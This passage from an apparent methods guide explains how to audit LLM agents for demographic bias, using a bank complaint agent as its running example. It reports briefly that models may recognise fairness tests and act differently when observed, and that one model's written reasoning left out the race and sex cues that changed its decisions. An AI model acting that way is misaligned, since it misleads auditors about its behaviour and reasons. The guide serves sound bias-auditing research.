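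Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues (2026) compared all four in *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias*. They took questions from an existing collection of user queries and generated more variants, choosing questions whose right answer did not depend on the user's race or sex. The questions were about whether to see a doctor for some symptoms, what salary to request for a job, and whether an employer or someone else had broken the law. They added cues of race and sex and sent 14.8 million prompts to three models: LLaMA-3.1 8B, OLMo2-7B and GPT-5.2.

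They also asked the models to infer the user's race from the same prompts, with "Unknown" as a permitted answer. For prompts with a cue meant to suggest a Black user, the results were as follows:

| Cue | Example | LLaMA inferred a Black user | GPT-5.2 inferred a Black user | What else the cue changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated attribute | A memory note that the user is a Black male | 99.4% | 99.3% | Little |
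| First name | A memory note that the user's name is Tyrone | 4.7–11.2% | 8.6–35.6% | Impressions of class and other traits |
| Dialect | The question in African American Vernacular English | 14.5% | 9.7% | Grammar, vocabulary and formality |
| Prior conversation | An earlier chat about converting a Cadillac Escalade to electric power | under 2% | under 2% | Length, subject and style |

OLMo recognised 65.1% of the stated attributes and took almost everyone else to be white.

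The figures for names are lower than those in the teacher audit, where the race and sex that models reported matched the intended ones more than 90% of the time in most cases. The studies' designs probably explain much of the difference. Gaebler and colleagues used full names chosen to signal identity strongly, while Tonneau and colleagues used only first names and let the models decline to guess.

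### When the cues disagree

The choice of cue often determined which group appeared to be at a disadvantage. In eight of the nine combinations of model and task that Tonneau and colleagues tested, at least one cue suggested that Black users got more favourable answers while another suggested that white users did, with confidence intervals that did not overlap. Cues for sex also conflicted in this way in eight of the nine combinations. A single cue disagreed with the direction shown by most cues 32.4% of the time for race and 22.6% for sex. These percentages are better read as a measure of inconsistency than as an error rate, because the majority isn't necessarily right. Dialect and prior conversations disagreed with the majority most often, and names rarely did.

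The study also measured how much each cue shifted a model's answers from those it gave to the same question without any cue. Different lists of names shifted the answers in nearly the same way, with a correlation of about 0.99, although the lists had few names in common. The shifts from names and from stated attributes had a correlation of about 0.84. The shifts from dialect had a correlation of only about 0.49 with those from the other cues.

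The type of cue affected the models' answers more than the race it suggested. For example, adding a name changed the answers in much the same way whether the name suggested a Black or a white person. The changes had a correlation of 0.98 between Black and white versions of the same cue, and 0.66 between different cues for the same race.

An auditor should compare one name with another rather than a named customer with an anonymous one. If the complaint agent asks for documents less often when a complaint is unsigned, the difference may be due only to the missing name. An anonymous file also isn't neutral about race, since LLaMA and OLMo treated nearly all users as white when there was no cue.

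Differences in how a model treats dialects are also hard to attribute to race. OLMo never inferred that a user was Black from African American Vernacular English, yet it had the largest dialect gaps of the three models, with outcomes between 8% lower and 8% higher than for standard English depending on the task. Its answers may have depended only on the grammar and vocabulary. Tonneau and colleagues found that a standard readability score, based on sentence length and word complexity, predicted the answers in all nine combinations. If the complaint agent asked for documents whenever a message was hard to parse, and this affected group B more, the bank would have a possible case of disparate impact rather than disparate treatment.

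Haq and Saldías (2026), in *Dialect vs Demographics*, examined the contrast between dialect and stated identity more closely. They asked two smaller models, Gemma-3-12B and Qwen-3-VL-8B, to respond in one sentence to each of 2,219 openings of Wikipedia sentences on gender, race, religion and politics. In some prompts the user claimed to be a Black, white or Singaporean man working as a sales executive. In others the user stated no identity but wrote the request in African American Vernacular English, Singlish or standard English.

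Stating a Black identity raised the refusal rate and produced answers less similar to the original Wikipedia text. Using dialect brought refusals close to zero and made the answers slightly more similar to the original, but also more negative in tone, especially on politics and religion. Haq and Saldías conclude that safety training has made models react much more to explicit words about identity than to indirect signs of it. If an audit of the complaint agent used only stated attributes, it might therefore find refusals that most customers in group B would never get.

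But their prompts differ in more than dialect. The standard English version is only an instruction to write a short response. The African American English version begins with "Yo" and a request for help, and asks for a "quick lil'" answer. Some of the effect could come from informality or asking for help. Haq and Saldías checked their wording against linguistic guidelines but did not recruit native speakers to write it. They present the results as evidence about dialect signals, not natural speech.

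### What else a name conveys

Audits that use names assume that a name affects people's responses only through the race it suggests, an assumption that *An Empirical Justification for the Use of Racially Distinctive Names* (2017) calls excludability. But Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2024), in *What Is Perceived When Race Is Perceived and Why It Matters*, cite several studies in which distinctively Black names also triggered beliefs about social class and criminal records. Some names also appear far more often than others in a language model's training data, and the model might treat a rare name differently whatever group it suggests.

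Class alone could produce the whole gap in the complaint agent's requests. Suppose an auditor uses 12 names for each group, and the agent asks for documents in 15% of cases when the name suggests a well-off customer and 45% when it suggests a poor one, regardless of group. If 2 of the group A names and 10 of the group B names suggest a poor customer, the request rates are:

Group A: (10 × 15% + 2 × 45%) / 12 = 20%

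Group B: (2 × 15% + 10 × 45%) / 12 = 40%

To detect this, the auditor can show each name to a separate copy of the model and ask for the customer's likely race, sex, age and income. The auditor has to keep these questions out of the runs in which the agent handles complaints, since they could affect what it does. The auditor can then compare names within a group. In this example, names that suggest a high income would have the same 15% request rate in group B as in group A.

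A second set of names, balanced for class, would show no gap, but the first result would still be valid. If the original names are typical of the bank's customers, people in group B do get twice as many requests. The auditor should report both figures, because the second helps explain the burden that the first describes.

Asking a model what a cue conveys has limits, as OLMo's response to dialect showed. An auditor with access to the model's internal workings can test this more directly. Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, added a line to anonymous résumés saying that the candidate belonged to a college's alumni network. Howard and Morehouse, both historically Black colleges, signalled a Black candidate, and Georgetown and Emory signalled a white one. The models favoured candidates from the historically Black colleges,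 but colleges also differ in prestige.

To check whether race was involved, Karvonen and Marks used a separate set of texts with known racial cues. They averaged the model's internal activations (the numbers it computes while reading) separately for the Black and white versions, and took the difference between the averages as a direction that represents race. They then shifted each résumé's activations along that direction to the midpoint between the two groups, and did the same with a direction for sex. This greatly reduced the preference for the historically Black colleges. Across all their tests, including those with names, the remaining gaps were typically under 1 percentage point and always under 2.5. Scores on a general knowledge test fell by 0.1 to 3.7 points.

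This is good evidence that the college line worked partly through something the models associate with race. It doesn't separate race from class, because the direction could include whatever the models associate with both.

### Can race change while all else stays equal?

Kohler-Hausmann objects to the idea behind such experiments, that race can be changed while everything else about a person stays the same. If racial categories are products of slavery, segregation and other social history, then race affects the meaning of everything else in a file. For example, segregation and neglect have left large differences between schools, so an employer may read the same high school diploma differently for a Black applicant than for a white one. Giving the Black applicant a diploma from a well-known, mostly white school doesn't solve the problem, because that would also suggest a particular kind of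 person.

Sen and Wasow (2016), in *Race as a 'Bundle of Sticks'*, agree that race is not a single thing but think researchers can study its parts. They propose two kinds of study. One measures how people respond to a racial cue, as a correspondence audit does. The other varies one element within a racial group, as when the auditor compares group B names that suggest different incomes. Kohler-Hausmann doubts that the parts would have the same effects once separated, because each gets its meaning from the whole.

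The usual defence of audits is that they don't need to change anybody's race. In *Causal Effects of Perceived Immutable Characteristics*, Greiner and Rubin (2011) proposed studying the effect of perceived traits instead of actual ones. On this view, the experiment acts on the decision-maker by changing the cue they receive. The complaint agent fits this description well, because an auditor can change the name on a file and run the agent again.

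Hu and Kohler-Hausmann reply that perceiving a person's race includes perceiving much else about them. In their example, a prosecutor reads two files that both show no prior arrests. If the prosecutor believes that Black people face a higher risk of arrest, a clean record is unexpectedly good in a Black defendant's file and ordinary in the other. The defendants then have the same record but differ in how it compares with what the prosecutor expected. A researcher who calls unequal charges discriminatory is therefore relying on a moral judgment that people with the same record deserve the same treatment.

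The same problem would arise if the auditor tried to control for class by adding a $150,000 salary to every complaint. That salary might seem ordinary with one name but surprising with another, and that surprise could itself prompt a request for documents.

An auditor can still measure how the agent responds to a name. Kohler-Hausmann accepts that audits are valuable, and argues that they are persuasive because most people agree that the candidates in them should be treated alike. The bank can openly state a similar standard, that whether a customer has to send documents should depend on the charge and the account record. If the agent asks for documents more often under group B names, it violates that standard, whether it is responding to race, class or both.

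The objection does limit how the auditor should describe the result. The experiment supports the claim that "the agent asked for documents 20 points more often under these names." Saying "race raises the request rate by 20 points" suggests that race has the same effect for every cue, and the disagreement between cues that Tonneau and colleagues found is evidence against that.

### Realistic cases

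Even carefully matched cases can mislead if they are too simple. Karvonen and Marks first gave models résumés and a short instruction to screen candidates without bias. The models invited Black and white candidates, and men and women, to interview at nearly equal rates. The researchers then added details that a real employer might include, such as the company's name, location and culture, or an instruction to accept only the top 10% of candidates. Differences in interview rates rose to as much as 12 percentage points, always in favour of Black over white candidates and women over men.

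The effect of each detail was hard to predict. GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash had racial gaps of 6 to 9 points when the prompt included information from Meta's careers page and asked for a yes-or-no answer. The gaps disappeared when the models had to write out their reasoning first, but came back when the instructions also limited interviews to the top 10%. Karvonen and Marks suspected that Meta's language about diversity was responsible, but the gaps were about as large after they deleted it.

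Reading the models' explanations would not have revealed any of this. Claude 4 Sonnet changed its decision on 63 résumés when the demographic cue changed, but its written reasoning did not mention race or sex in any of those cases.

Tests that use short descriptions of cases may understate disparate treatment. In *When Names Change Verdicts*, Basu and Chakraborty (2026) gave 11 models short written cases from ten fields, including lending and customer service. Changing names or other signs of identity altered 2.2% of decisions, fewer than the roughly 5% that changed after trivial edits such as swapping a synonym. Changing credentials or the prestige of a source altered 5.8%. An auditor who changes a college along with a name could therefore be measuring the effect of prestige.

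More context does not always produce a gap. The teacher audit used long, detailed files, and its results changed little when the researchers substituted another district. The safest course for the bank is to test the agent with the instructions, tools and account records it normally uses. If the agent works within a monthly refund budget, for example, the test should include that budget, since a limit on interviews changed the results in Karvonen and Marks's experiment.

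Realism may also matter because subjects can behave differently when they know they are being tested, as human decision-makers do. *Infrequent Identity Signals and Detection Risks in Audit Correspondence Studies* describes an experiment in which researchers sent more than one message from members of an uncommon minority group. Some recipients could tell they were being studied, and this lowered the measured discrimination.

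A language model could plausibly recognise a fairness test too, since its training data probably includes accounts of the résumé experiments. This might explain why the models in Karvonen and Marks's study looked fair in the simple setting. But they did not test whether the models recognised the simple version as an audit, and the added details could have changed the decisions for other reasons. The auditor can reduce the risk by avoiding famous names such as Lakisha and Jamal, starting a new session for each version and mixing the test complaints with ordinary ones. The auditor can also ask a separate copy of the model whether each file looks like a test, then check whether the gap in treatment is smaller for the files it flags.

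### Checking the matched set

Before running anything, the auditor should compare the versions line by line. The charge amount, dates, account age and reason for the complaint should be the same in every version. Within each version, the customer's name and pronouns should be consistent, and the email address should match the name, because a mismatch could look like fraud and lead the agent to ask for documents.

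Pairs that differ in dialect need a closer check because rewriting a complaint in another dialect can change its meaning. Tonneau and colleagues had a native speaker of African American Vernacular English review their translations. The auditor could also ask people who don't know the purpose of the test to list the facts in each version, and discard any pair whose lists differ. Rewording the complaint without changing the apparent identity would show how much difference wording alone makes.

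The auditor has to exclude complaints to which the customer's sex is relevant. If a complaint concerns a charge wrongly applied during maternity leave, changing the customer from Emily to Greg makes the story odd, and the agent may have a good reason to ask questions. The auditor should decide which complaints to exclude before seeing any results, so that the results can't influence the choice.

The cue should also reach the agent at the same step in every version. *Audit Experiments of Racial Discrimination and the Importance of Symmetry* discusses this problem in email audits, where the recipient may see some cues before opening the message and others only afterwards. One solution is to reveal all the cues before the recipient decides whether to open the message. The same problem arises with the complaint agent if one version has the name in the message and another has it only in the account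 record, which the agent may not look up.

Some versions will not produce a usable decision. In the teacher audit, one model, Mixtral 8x7B, gave no readable rating for 25.7% of the applications, and the rate was 6.3 percentage points higher for Asian candidates than for white ones. Dropping the unrated applications would have hidden this difference.

Finally, each group needs several names. Gaebler and colleagues used 20 for each combination of race and sex, and found that individual names had little effect beyond the group they signalled. Tonneau and colleagues used 50 from each of three sources. With only one name per group, the result can depend on which names the auditor picks. In the example of the 12 names, an auditor who picked one at random from each group would have a 69% chance of finding that the agent asks group B for documents 30 percentage points more often, a 28% chance of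 finding no gap, and a 3% chance of finding a 30-point gap in the opposite direction. No single pair would show the average gap over all the names, which is 20 points.

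## Tests that assign a demographic persona to the agent

Some researchers give the agent itself a demographic identity, called an agent persona, rather than changing the apparent identity of the customer as a matched set does. Their prompt might begin "You are Clara, a 42-year-old woman with two children at home," and they compare what the agent does as Clara with what it does as somebody else.

Some personas describe a worker, as when a bank gives its complaint agent a name and a life story. Others describe a person the agent stands in for, such as a voter in a simulated election or the owner of a personal assistant. These tests answer different questions from a matched set:

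| Whose identity changes | Example | What a difference shows |
|---|---|---|
| The person the agent decides about | The name on the complaint | The agent treats customers differently because of the name |
| The agent | The complaint agent works as Clara or as Greg | The agent works differently, possibly in the same way for every customer |
| The person the agent stands in for | A customer's own assistant decides whether to dispute a charge | The assistant acts differently for different users |

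*From Single to Societal* (Li, Liu and Feng, 2025) paired an agent that had a persona with one that had none. The two agents disagreed about a science question or a debatable claim, and the study supplied their opening answers in advance so that only the persona varied. It separately measured "insistence", how often the agent with the persona kept its position, and "trustworthiness", how often the other agent gave way to it. Averaged over models and tasks, the gap between the highest-scoring and lowest-scoring personas was 4.7 percentage points for insistence and 6.7 for trustworthiness. With GPT-4o, White personas persuaded the other agent in 66.4% of persuasion tests, at least 9.9 percentage points less often than personas of any other race.

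Only trustworthiness resembles the treatment of a customer, because it measures how an agent responds to someone else's identity. But that response can also depend on the agent's own persona. When both agents had personas, they gave way more often to an agent who shared their own. A bank that gives its complaint agent a persona, such as Clara, should therefore run its matched complaints under that persona, because it might make the agent more generous to some customers than it would be without one.

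### Stated views and simulated choices

The best-known persona test compares a model's answers about groups with the choices it makes in character. In *Actions Speak Louder Than Words*, Li, Shirado and Das (2025) first gave a model one attribute, such as "female", and had it write a name and a description of a person. They then gave the model that description in a new prompt and had it choose between two actions.

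The four situations were whether to evacuate after a flood warning, whether to join a protest against official-sounding advice, whether to share an article attacking a rival candidate, and whether to become an astronaut or a plumber. Testing each one for gender, race and political ideology gave 12 cases. Each of six models wrote 100 personas per attribute in every situation.

To get the models' stated views, the researchers described someone who had already made one of these choices and asked for that person's most likely gender, race or ideology. "Unknown" was a permitted answer. In both tests they measured the gap between the highest and lowest group. The results for four generations of OpenAI models were:

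| Model | Significant gaps when asked directly | Average gap | Significant gaps in simulated choices | Average gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 12 of 12 | 81 points | 2 of 12 | 7 points |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 9 of 12 | 74 points | 10 of 12 | 55 points |
| GPT-4-turbo | 0 of 12 | 0 points | 9 of 12 | 51 points |
| GPT-4o | 1 of 12 | 8 points | 11 of 12 | 55 points |

Some of the gaps between groups in GPT-4o's simulations were close to the largest possible. Of 100 Asian personas, 99 stayed away from the protest, while every Black and Native American persona joined it.

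The results don't establish that newer models hide their bias better. "Unknown" is a sensible answer to the direct question, and the simulation offers no equivalent. GPT-3's simulated gaps were also small partly because most of its personas made the same choice whatever their description. The newer models may be better at playing a part, and Li, Shirado and Das accept that the gaps could be a side effect of greater ability.

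The personas' choices were also inconsistent. About 91% of GPT-4o's personas chose to be astronauts when the model was given a gender, but only 32% did when it was given a political ideology. These results conflict because the personas with an assigned ideology presumably have a gender too. The model seems to have based most of each character on the one attribute it was given.

### An atlas of everyday cases

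In a November 2026 follow-up, *A Crowd-Audited Atlas of Implicit Bias in LLM-Powered Agents*, Alexander, Li and colleagues looked for such gaps across ordinary life. They took 268 activities from a US government survey of how people spend their time and paired each with race, gender identity and political ideology, making 804 pairings. For each pairing, GPT-5.4 wrote a scenario with two reasonable actions, wrote 20 personas per group, and chose an action for each persona. The team kept 506 cases. In one, an unknown person tries the front door, and 80% of female personas but 15% of male personas set off an outdoor siren. In another, 75% of very conservative personas wait for the paper version of a census form, while all personas in the other groups complete it online.

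The procedure searched for gaps, so the 506 cases do not show that agents are biased in 63% of everyday decisions. If a scenario produced no significant gap, GPT-5.4 received the result and wrote a new scenario aimed at producing one, with up to three attempts in all. The share of cases with a gap therefore depends heavily on how good GPT-5.4 was at rewriting scenarios.

Repeated attempts also make the search more likely to find a gap by chance. The researchers counted a gap as significant if chance alone would produce one that large less than 5% of the time, and did not adjust for the number of attempts. If personas had no effect, three attempts would still find a significant gap for up to 1 − 0.95³, or 14%, of pairings, which is about 115 of the 804. Chance therefore can't explain most of the atlas, but it may explain some of the weaker cases.

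The team then re-ran 306 cases on Gemini 3.8 Flash and Qwen3.8-Max, and the groups' choices fell in a broadly similar order in 93% of cases on Gemini and 94% on Qwen. This agreement is weaker support than it appears because both models received persona descriptions that GPT-5.4 had written, so the three models may have agreed only because they all follow descriptions.

Finally, 500 US adults compared pairs of cases and chose the one that more deserved a bias review. On repeated pairs, they agreed only 52.9% of the time, compared with 50% expected by chance, but some cases stood out when the team pooled all 8,010 choices. Political ideology was the only attribute for which the size of the gap predicted a case's priority. One reviewer objected that the siren case made women seem scared, while another thought the women's choice was fitting. Crowd judgments can identify cases worth examining,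 but may miss stereotypes that the reviewers share.

### Task performance under irrelevant personas

Personas can also change how well an agent performs. In *From Biased Chatbots to Biased Agents*, Cao, Sun and Yue (2025) tested 23 personas, such as "Asian" and "farmer", on household planning, online shopping, a card game, operating-system commands and database queries. Before each task, they told the model in a short exchange to adopt a persona. The largest drop, 26.2 points, was in the card game, where DeepSeek-V3 scored 71.2 with no persona and 45.0 as someone from Africa.

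Personas raised some scores and lowered others. A White persona raised DeepSeek-V3's card-game score to 77.0 but caused Qwen3's largest drop, from 61.7 to 37.9. Five of the six racial and regional personas improved DeepSeek-V3's household planning. Scores for operating-system commands and database queries mostly changed by only a few points.

The "no persona" baseline is also a problem because it left out the whole opening exchange. All six racial and regional personas lowered the card scores of GPT-4o-mini and Qwen3, so role-playing of any kind may have lowered them. A better baseline would use the same exchange with an uninformative role, such as "a person". Comparing personas with each other also avoids the problem, and for DeepSeek-V3 the gap is then even larger, at 32 points between the White persona and the persona from Africa.

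This is a good reason not to give a working agent a demographic identity it doesn't need, but it isn't evidence of disparate treatment, since nobody is treated worse when an agent plays cards badly. If the complaint agent misread more account records when assigned the Clara persona, customers in both groups could suffer equally.

### Does a gap between personas show disparate treatment?

In the two-step tests, the same model writes the reasons for a choice and then makes the choice. In one case in the atlas, a persona with a painful rash can book a slot through an app or call a nearby clinic. When GPT-5.4 wrote the personas, its instructions included the question of whether the person prioritises "a clearly available appointment or a more familiar point of contact". Later, 18 of the 20 Asian personas booked through the app, and all 40 Pacific Islander and Native American personas called the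 clinic. Calling is the right choice for a woman whose description says she likes to speak to staff first, so any stereotype entered earlier, when the model wrote her preferences.

Li, Shirado and Das found evidence that this first step matters. Their instructions for the flood scenario asked the model to describe how likely the person was to evacuate. When they removed that request, or gave GPT-4o only a name and an attribute, the gender and race gaps in that scenario disappeared. The effect of removing the request was less clear for political ideology.

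Other simulations have the same weakness. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Generated Persona is a Promise with a Catch*, simulated US elections with personas that ranged from bare census data to descriptions written freely by a model. The more the model wrote, the further the results drifted from the real vote, until the Democrats won every state in the simulated 2024 election. An observer would have seen the bias only in the votes, but it came from the personas.

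Leaving out the description doesn't fully solve this, because a model can imagine the missing details. In *The Challenge of Using LLMs to Simulate Human Behavior*, Gui and Toubia (2023) asked a model to imagine a shopper looking at a product, and varied only the current price. The model's answer for what the shopper had paid last time rose with the current price. Changing "male" to "female" could similarly change the job, income or family that a model imagines.

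Some gaps may also reflect real differences between groups. Li, Shirado and Das took six predictions from published studies, for example that women evacuate more often than men, and GPT-4o's personas matched the direction of all six. The match is weak for the prediction that men choose to be astronauts more often than women, which was the only one of the 12 cases without a significant gap. The sizes of the gaps may not be realistic either, because in 48.6% of the atlas's cases all 20 personas in at least one group made the same choice, and real groups are rarely so uniform.

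A simulation meant to predict how a town will respond to a flood should include real differences between demographic groups, at their actual size. But those differences don't necessarily justify an agent treating an individual differently. In Los Angeles Department of Water and Power v. Manhart (1978), the Supreme Court held that an employer could not make individual women pay more into a pension fund than men, even though women as a group do live longer on average.

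### When the agent acts for a real person

The persona test is the right one when the agent represents someone affected by its choices. The clearest case is a personal assistant that guesses what its user wants, because the assigned identity belongs to the person affected. Alexander and colleagues give the example of an assistant that assumes a Native American user prefers informal contact. It might call a clinic instead of booking online and text a plumber instead of requesting a written estimate, leaving the user with fewer records to support a later complaint.

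*Et Tu, Brute?* (Priyanshu, Vijay and colleagues, 2026) shows how to run such a test without letting the model make up the user's details. It uses 32 profiles, covering every combination of two levels each of finances, employment, health, life events and neighbourhood. Every user was named Alex and made the same request, such as "I have a meeting in Chicago". The assistant recommended flights, health insurance or graduate programmes from a fixed list of 200 options. Eight of 13 models consistently recommended more expensive options to wealthier users. Claude Opus 4.8 had the largest gap, at $198 for flights.

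Wealth isn't a protected attribute. A richer user may also want a better seat, so the researchers had some users ask for the cheapest flight. Gemini 2.5 Flash still recommended flights averaging $336 to wealthy users and $128 to poor ones, which is hard to defend as a guess about what they wanted. The gap was only about $20 for GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.8. The profiles varied each factor separately, so the researchers could also trace the cause. Hiding the financial information nearly closed the gap in flight prices, while hiding other attributes mostly didn't.

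### Using fixed backgrounds

The same design works for race or sex. Suppose a customer's assistant has to decide whether to dispute a $40 bank charge. The auditor writes a set of user profiles that don't mention race or sex, then makes copies of each that differ only in the race or sex stated. The prompt should tell the agent that it is helping this user, because "You are Maria" invites it to act out a character.

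An auditor who already has model-written personas can find out where a gap comes from by removing every mention of the group from the descriptions and swapping the labels. With invented figures, the assistant might dispute the charge this often:

| Background | Labelled group A | Labelled group B |
|---|---|---|
| Written for group A | 80% | 78% |
| Written for group B | 52% | 50% |

An ordinary persona test would show a 30-point gap, 80% against 50%. The label accounts for 2 points of that gap and the backgrounds for 28. Real users have their own backgrounds, so the 2 points are the better estimate of how the assistant would respond to group membership alone. The 28 points would matter to a company that lets a model fill in missing parts of its users' profiles.

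Swapping demographic labels can create personas with odd combinations of traits. *The Personality Trap* (2026) cites earlier research in which bias grew when personas combined traits that rarely occur together in survey data. The auditor should drop profiles that would look strange under either label and, as with names, use several wordings for each group. *Compared to What?* (2026) lists varying the wording among the remedies for prompt edits that could be interpreted in several ways.

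Adding detail to a profile can also distort the test. When Gui and Toubia added a rival product's price to a simulation of Coca-Cola sales, the simulated shoppers bought Coke whenever it cost no more than the rival and never when it cost more, though real shoppers often don't check the rival's price. Similarly, mentioning a user's overdraft could make the assistant dispute every charge, whatever the user's group, and hide a difference that would appear with a more ordinary profile. The auditor can test for this by running the same profiles with and without the extra facts.

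## Separating the effect of identity from the effect of interaction history

An auditor who writes a complete case file chooses every difference between its two versions. But an agent that works through several steps writes part of the file itself. By the time the complaint agent decides on a refund, its history includes what it asked the customer, how it worded the question and what the customer sent back. All of this might have been different if the customer had a different name.

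### What a history can carry

Two customers who send in the same complaint can end up with different histories for several reasons:

- The customers may differ in ways that matter. One sends a bank statement that proves the charge was wrong, and the other sends one that proves it was right.
- The agent may have treated them differently at an earlier step, for example by asking only one of them for documents because of her name.
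- The history may contain new signs of identity. A bank statement can list payments to a church or a women's clinic, and a long reply reveals more about a person's way of writing than a short complaint does.

An audit that holds the interaction history fixed misses earlier unequal treatment, as the test of the refund step alone did. The auditor can include that treatment by letting the history vary, but the result then also reflects the agent's response to new signs of identity and relevant differences between the customers.

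Political scientists who use chatbots in experiments have the same difficulty. Fresh and Shin (2026), in *What Is the Causal Effect of a Conversation?*, imagine a study that randomly assigns people to a civil or a rude chatbot and then asks what they think of democratic institutions. A therapist assigned to the rude chatbot might calm it down, while an internet troll might insult it and make the conversation much ruder. The study would measure the effect of being assigned to the rude chatbot, but not the effect of a rude conversation, because participants also shape the conversation.

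An auditor who randomly assigns names to complaints can validly estimate the total effect of the name, but can't tell how much the agent's requests for documents contributed to it. Comparing customers the agent asked for documents with those it didn't ask doesn't show this either, because the agent may ask more often when a complaint looks weak.

### The crossed design

An auditor can separate the name from the history by testing every combination of the two:

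1. Run each complaint from the start under a group A name and again under a group B name, and save the history as it stands just before the refund decision.
2. Copy each saved history and replace the name with one from the other group.
3. Run the refund decision on all four versions, many times each.

Suppose the bank changes its agent, and the new version refunds group B customers five points less often at every history. It refunds 85% of those it didn't ask for documents, compared with 90% in group A, and 45% of those it did ask, compared with 50%. It still asks 20% of group A and 40% of group B. The four refund rates are:

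| | Histories recorded under A names | Histories recorded under B names |
|---|---|---|
| Agent sees an A name | 82% | 74% |
| Agent sees a B name | 77% | 69% |

The 77%, for example, comes from group A's mix of histories and group B's refund rates: 0.80 × 0.85 + 0.20 × 0.45.

Within a column, the histories are the same and only the name changes, which costs 5 points. Within a row, the name is the same and only the histories change, which costs 8. If R(c, h) is the refund rate when the agent sees a name from group c on histories recorded under names from group h, the total effect splits like this:

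R(A, A) − R(B, B) = [R(A, A) − R(B, A)] + [R(B, A) − R(B, B)]

82 − 69 = (82 − 77) + (77 − 69)

13 = 5 + 8

An auditor who tested only the refund step would find the 5 points. If the bank then corrected that step, group B would still get 8 fewer refunds per hundred customers.

### When the parts do not add up

The split is this clean because the name lowers the rate by 5 points whatever the history. In the variant discussed earlier, where the name matters only after a document request, the four rates are 82%, 80%, 74% and 70%. The total effect is then 2 points for the name and 10 for the history if the name is changed first, or 4 for the name and 8 for the history if the history is changed first.

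If an auditor starts from group A's rate of 82%, changing only the name shifts the rate by 2 points, and changing only the history shifts it by 8. These effects add up to 10 points, but changing both shifts the rate by 12. The other 2 points arise only when a B name and B histories are combined, because this agent asks group B more often and is also harsher on the group B customers it has asked.

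Triantafyllou, Sukovic and colleagues (2024), in *Counterfactual Effect Decomposition in Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making*, found the same problem in a more general setting. In one simulation, a clinician and an AI assistant treat a patient with sepsis, and the treatment fails. If the clinician had overruled the assistant at step 10, the treatment would have had about an 82% chance of success. Part of the effect of overruling the assistant comes through the later actions of the clinician and the assistant, and part through the patient's condition.

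If both parts are measured from what actually happened, they may not add up to the total. Triantafyllou and colleagues prove that they add up exactly if one part is measured from the actual case and the other is measured backwards from the changed case. In the sepsis example, later decisions account for about 37 of the 82 points and the patient's condition for about 45.

For the bank, this means pairing a name effect of 2 points with a history effect of 10, or 4 with 8. An auditor who has no reason to prefer either pair can average them, which gives 3 points for the name and 9 for the history. This average is the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a joint result among its causes. Publishing all four refund rates is better still, because readers can then calculate any of these splits themselves.

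### Who answers when the agent asks?

To run a complaint from the start, the auditor needs someone to reply when the agent asks for documents. In audits with thousands of runs, a second language model usually plays the customer. If this model is given the customer's group, it may behave differently for each group and create a gap that the tested agent did not cause. *SAGE* (2025), which presents such a user simulator, warns that simulators may produce stereotyped behaviour when their instructions include attributes of a minority group.

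Consider an agent that ignores names completely. It asks 40% of customers for documents, whoever they are. It refunds 90% of those it doesn't ask, 60% of those who send the documents and 10% of those who don't. If the simulated customers in group A send documents 80% of the time and those in group B 60% of the time, the refund rates are:

Group A: 0.60 × 0.90 + 0.40 × (0.80 × 0.60 + 0.20 × 0.10) = 0.74

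Group B: 0.60 × 0.90 + 0.40 × (0.60 × 0.60 + 0.40 × 0.10) = 0.70

The crossed design would report a history effect of 4 points, and all of it would come from the simulator.

Giving every simulated customer the same facts removes much of this risk. In *MedRoundsQA* (2026), a test of medical consultations, the simulated patients for a given case all work from the same clinical note and differ only in how they talk. They must answer only from the note and express uncertainty if the doctor asks about something it doesn't cover. The bank's auditor could also hide the customer's name from the simulator and have ordinary software add it to each message before the agent sees it.

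A simulator that doesn't know the customer's name can still respond to the agent's tone. If the agent is curt with group B and the simulated customer gives up, the agent caused the loss, and it counts as part of the history effect. Fully scripted replies would miss this, so it's worth running both the simulated and scripted versions.

Neither version shows how real customers would fare. *Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) compared simulated users with people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria who completed 18 online shopping tasks, such as changing an order, with a customer service agent built on GPT-4o. The simulated users were more polite, using words such as "please" or "thank you" in 39% of their messages compared with 20% for real people, and they asked questions about twice as often.

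The agent's success rate also depended on which model simulated the user. On the full set of 115 tasks, the same agent succeeded 67% of the time with Claude Sonnet 3.7 as the user and 76% with Claude Sonnet 4.5.

Among the US participants, the agent completed 50.6% of tasks for white speakers of Standard American English and 39.4% for Black speakers of African American Vernacular English. The gap persisted after the researchers accounted for age, education, experience with AI and task difficulty. It was widest among people aged 55 and over, at 19 points, although only 22 of the Black participants were in that age group. The simulated users' results were also less accurate for the Black participants, with an average error of 20 points compared with 12.

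This gap doesn't measure disparate treatment, since the participants wrote their own messages and the agent may have responded to wording, missing details or dialect. But an audit that used only simulated customers could miss a gap of this size because it wouldn't include the messages that produced the gap.

### Replaying a run from the middle

The crossed design depends on being able to return an agent to an earlier point and change one thing. Shah (2026), in *Causal Agent Replay*, built a tool that does this in order to find out which step caused an agent to fail. It treats a run as a chain

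τ = [s₀, (a₁, o₁), (a₂, o₂), …, (aₙ, oₙ), y],

where each action aₖ is a random draw from the agent's policy given sₖ, everything the agent had before it at that step. The tool result that comes back is oₖ, and y is a score for the final outcome. A replay works as follows:

1. During the original run, record the system's instructions, the descriptions of its tools, every message, every action and every tool result.
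2. Rebuild the exact state the agent was in before the chosen step.
3. Make one change.
4. Let the agent carry on from there, making all its later decisions afresh, until the case ends.
5. Repeat this many times, and compare the range of outcomes with the original.

The tool offers five kinds of change, each of which has a use in the complaint example:

| Change | Use with the complaint agent |
|---|---|
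| Draw the action again | Let it decide again whether to ask for documents |
| Force an action | Make it ask |
| Replace a tool result | Alter what the account lookup returned |
| Edit the history | Change the customer's name |
| Swap the model | Have a newer model make the refund decision |

Replay is rarely exact. A model running on a company's servers can give different answers to identical input even at its least random setting, partly because the servers group requests in ways that affect the arithmetic. Shah's tool therefore reports how often a replay reproduces the original action. In Shah's tests, a single local model with a fixed random seed repeated itself exactly.

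Tools also make replay difficult, because re-running a refund would pay out real money. Shah used mock tools that return reproducible results. This works well if the auditor re-runs only the refund decision. If the auditor re-runs more of the interaction, the agent may look up something it didn't look up in the original run, and the mock tools will have no recorded result to return.

#### Re-rolling later steps

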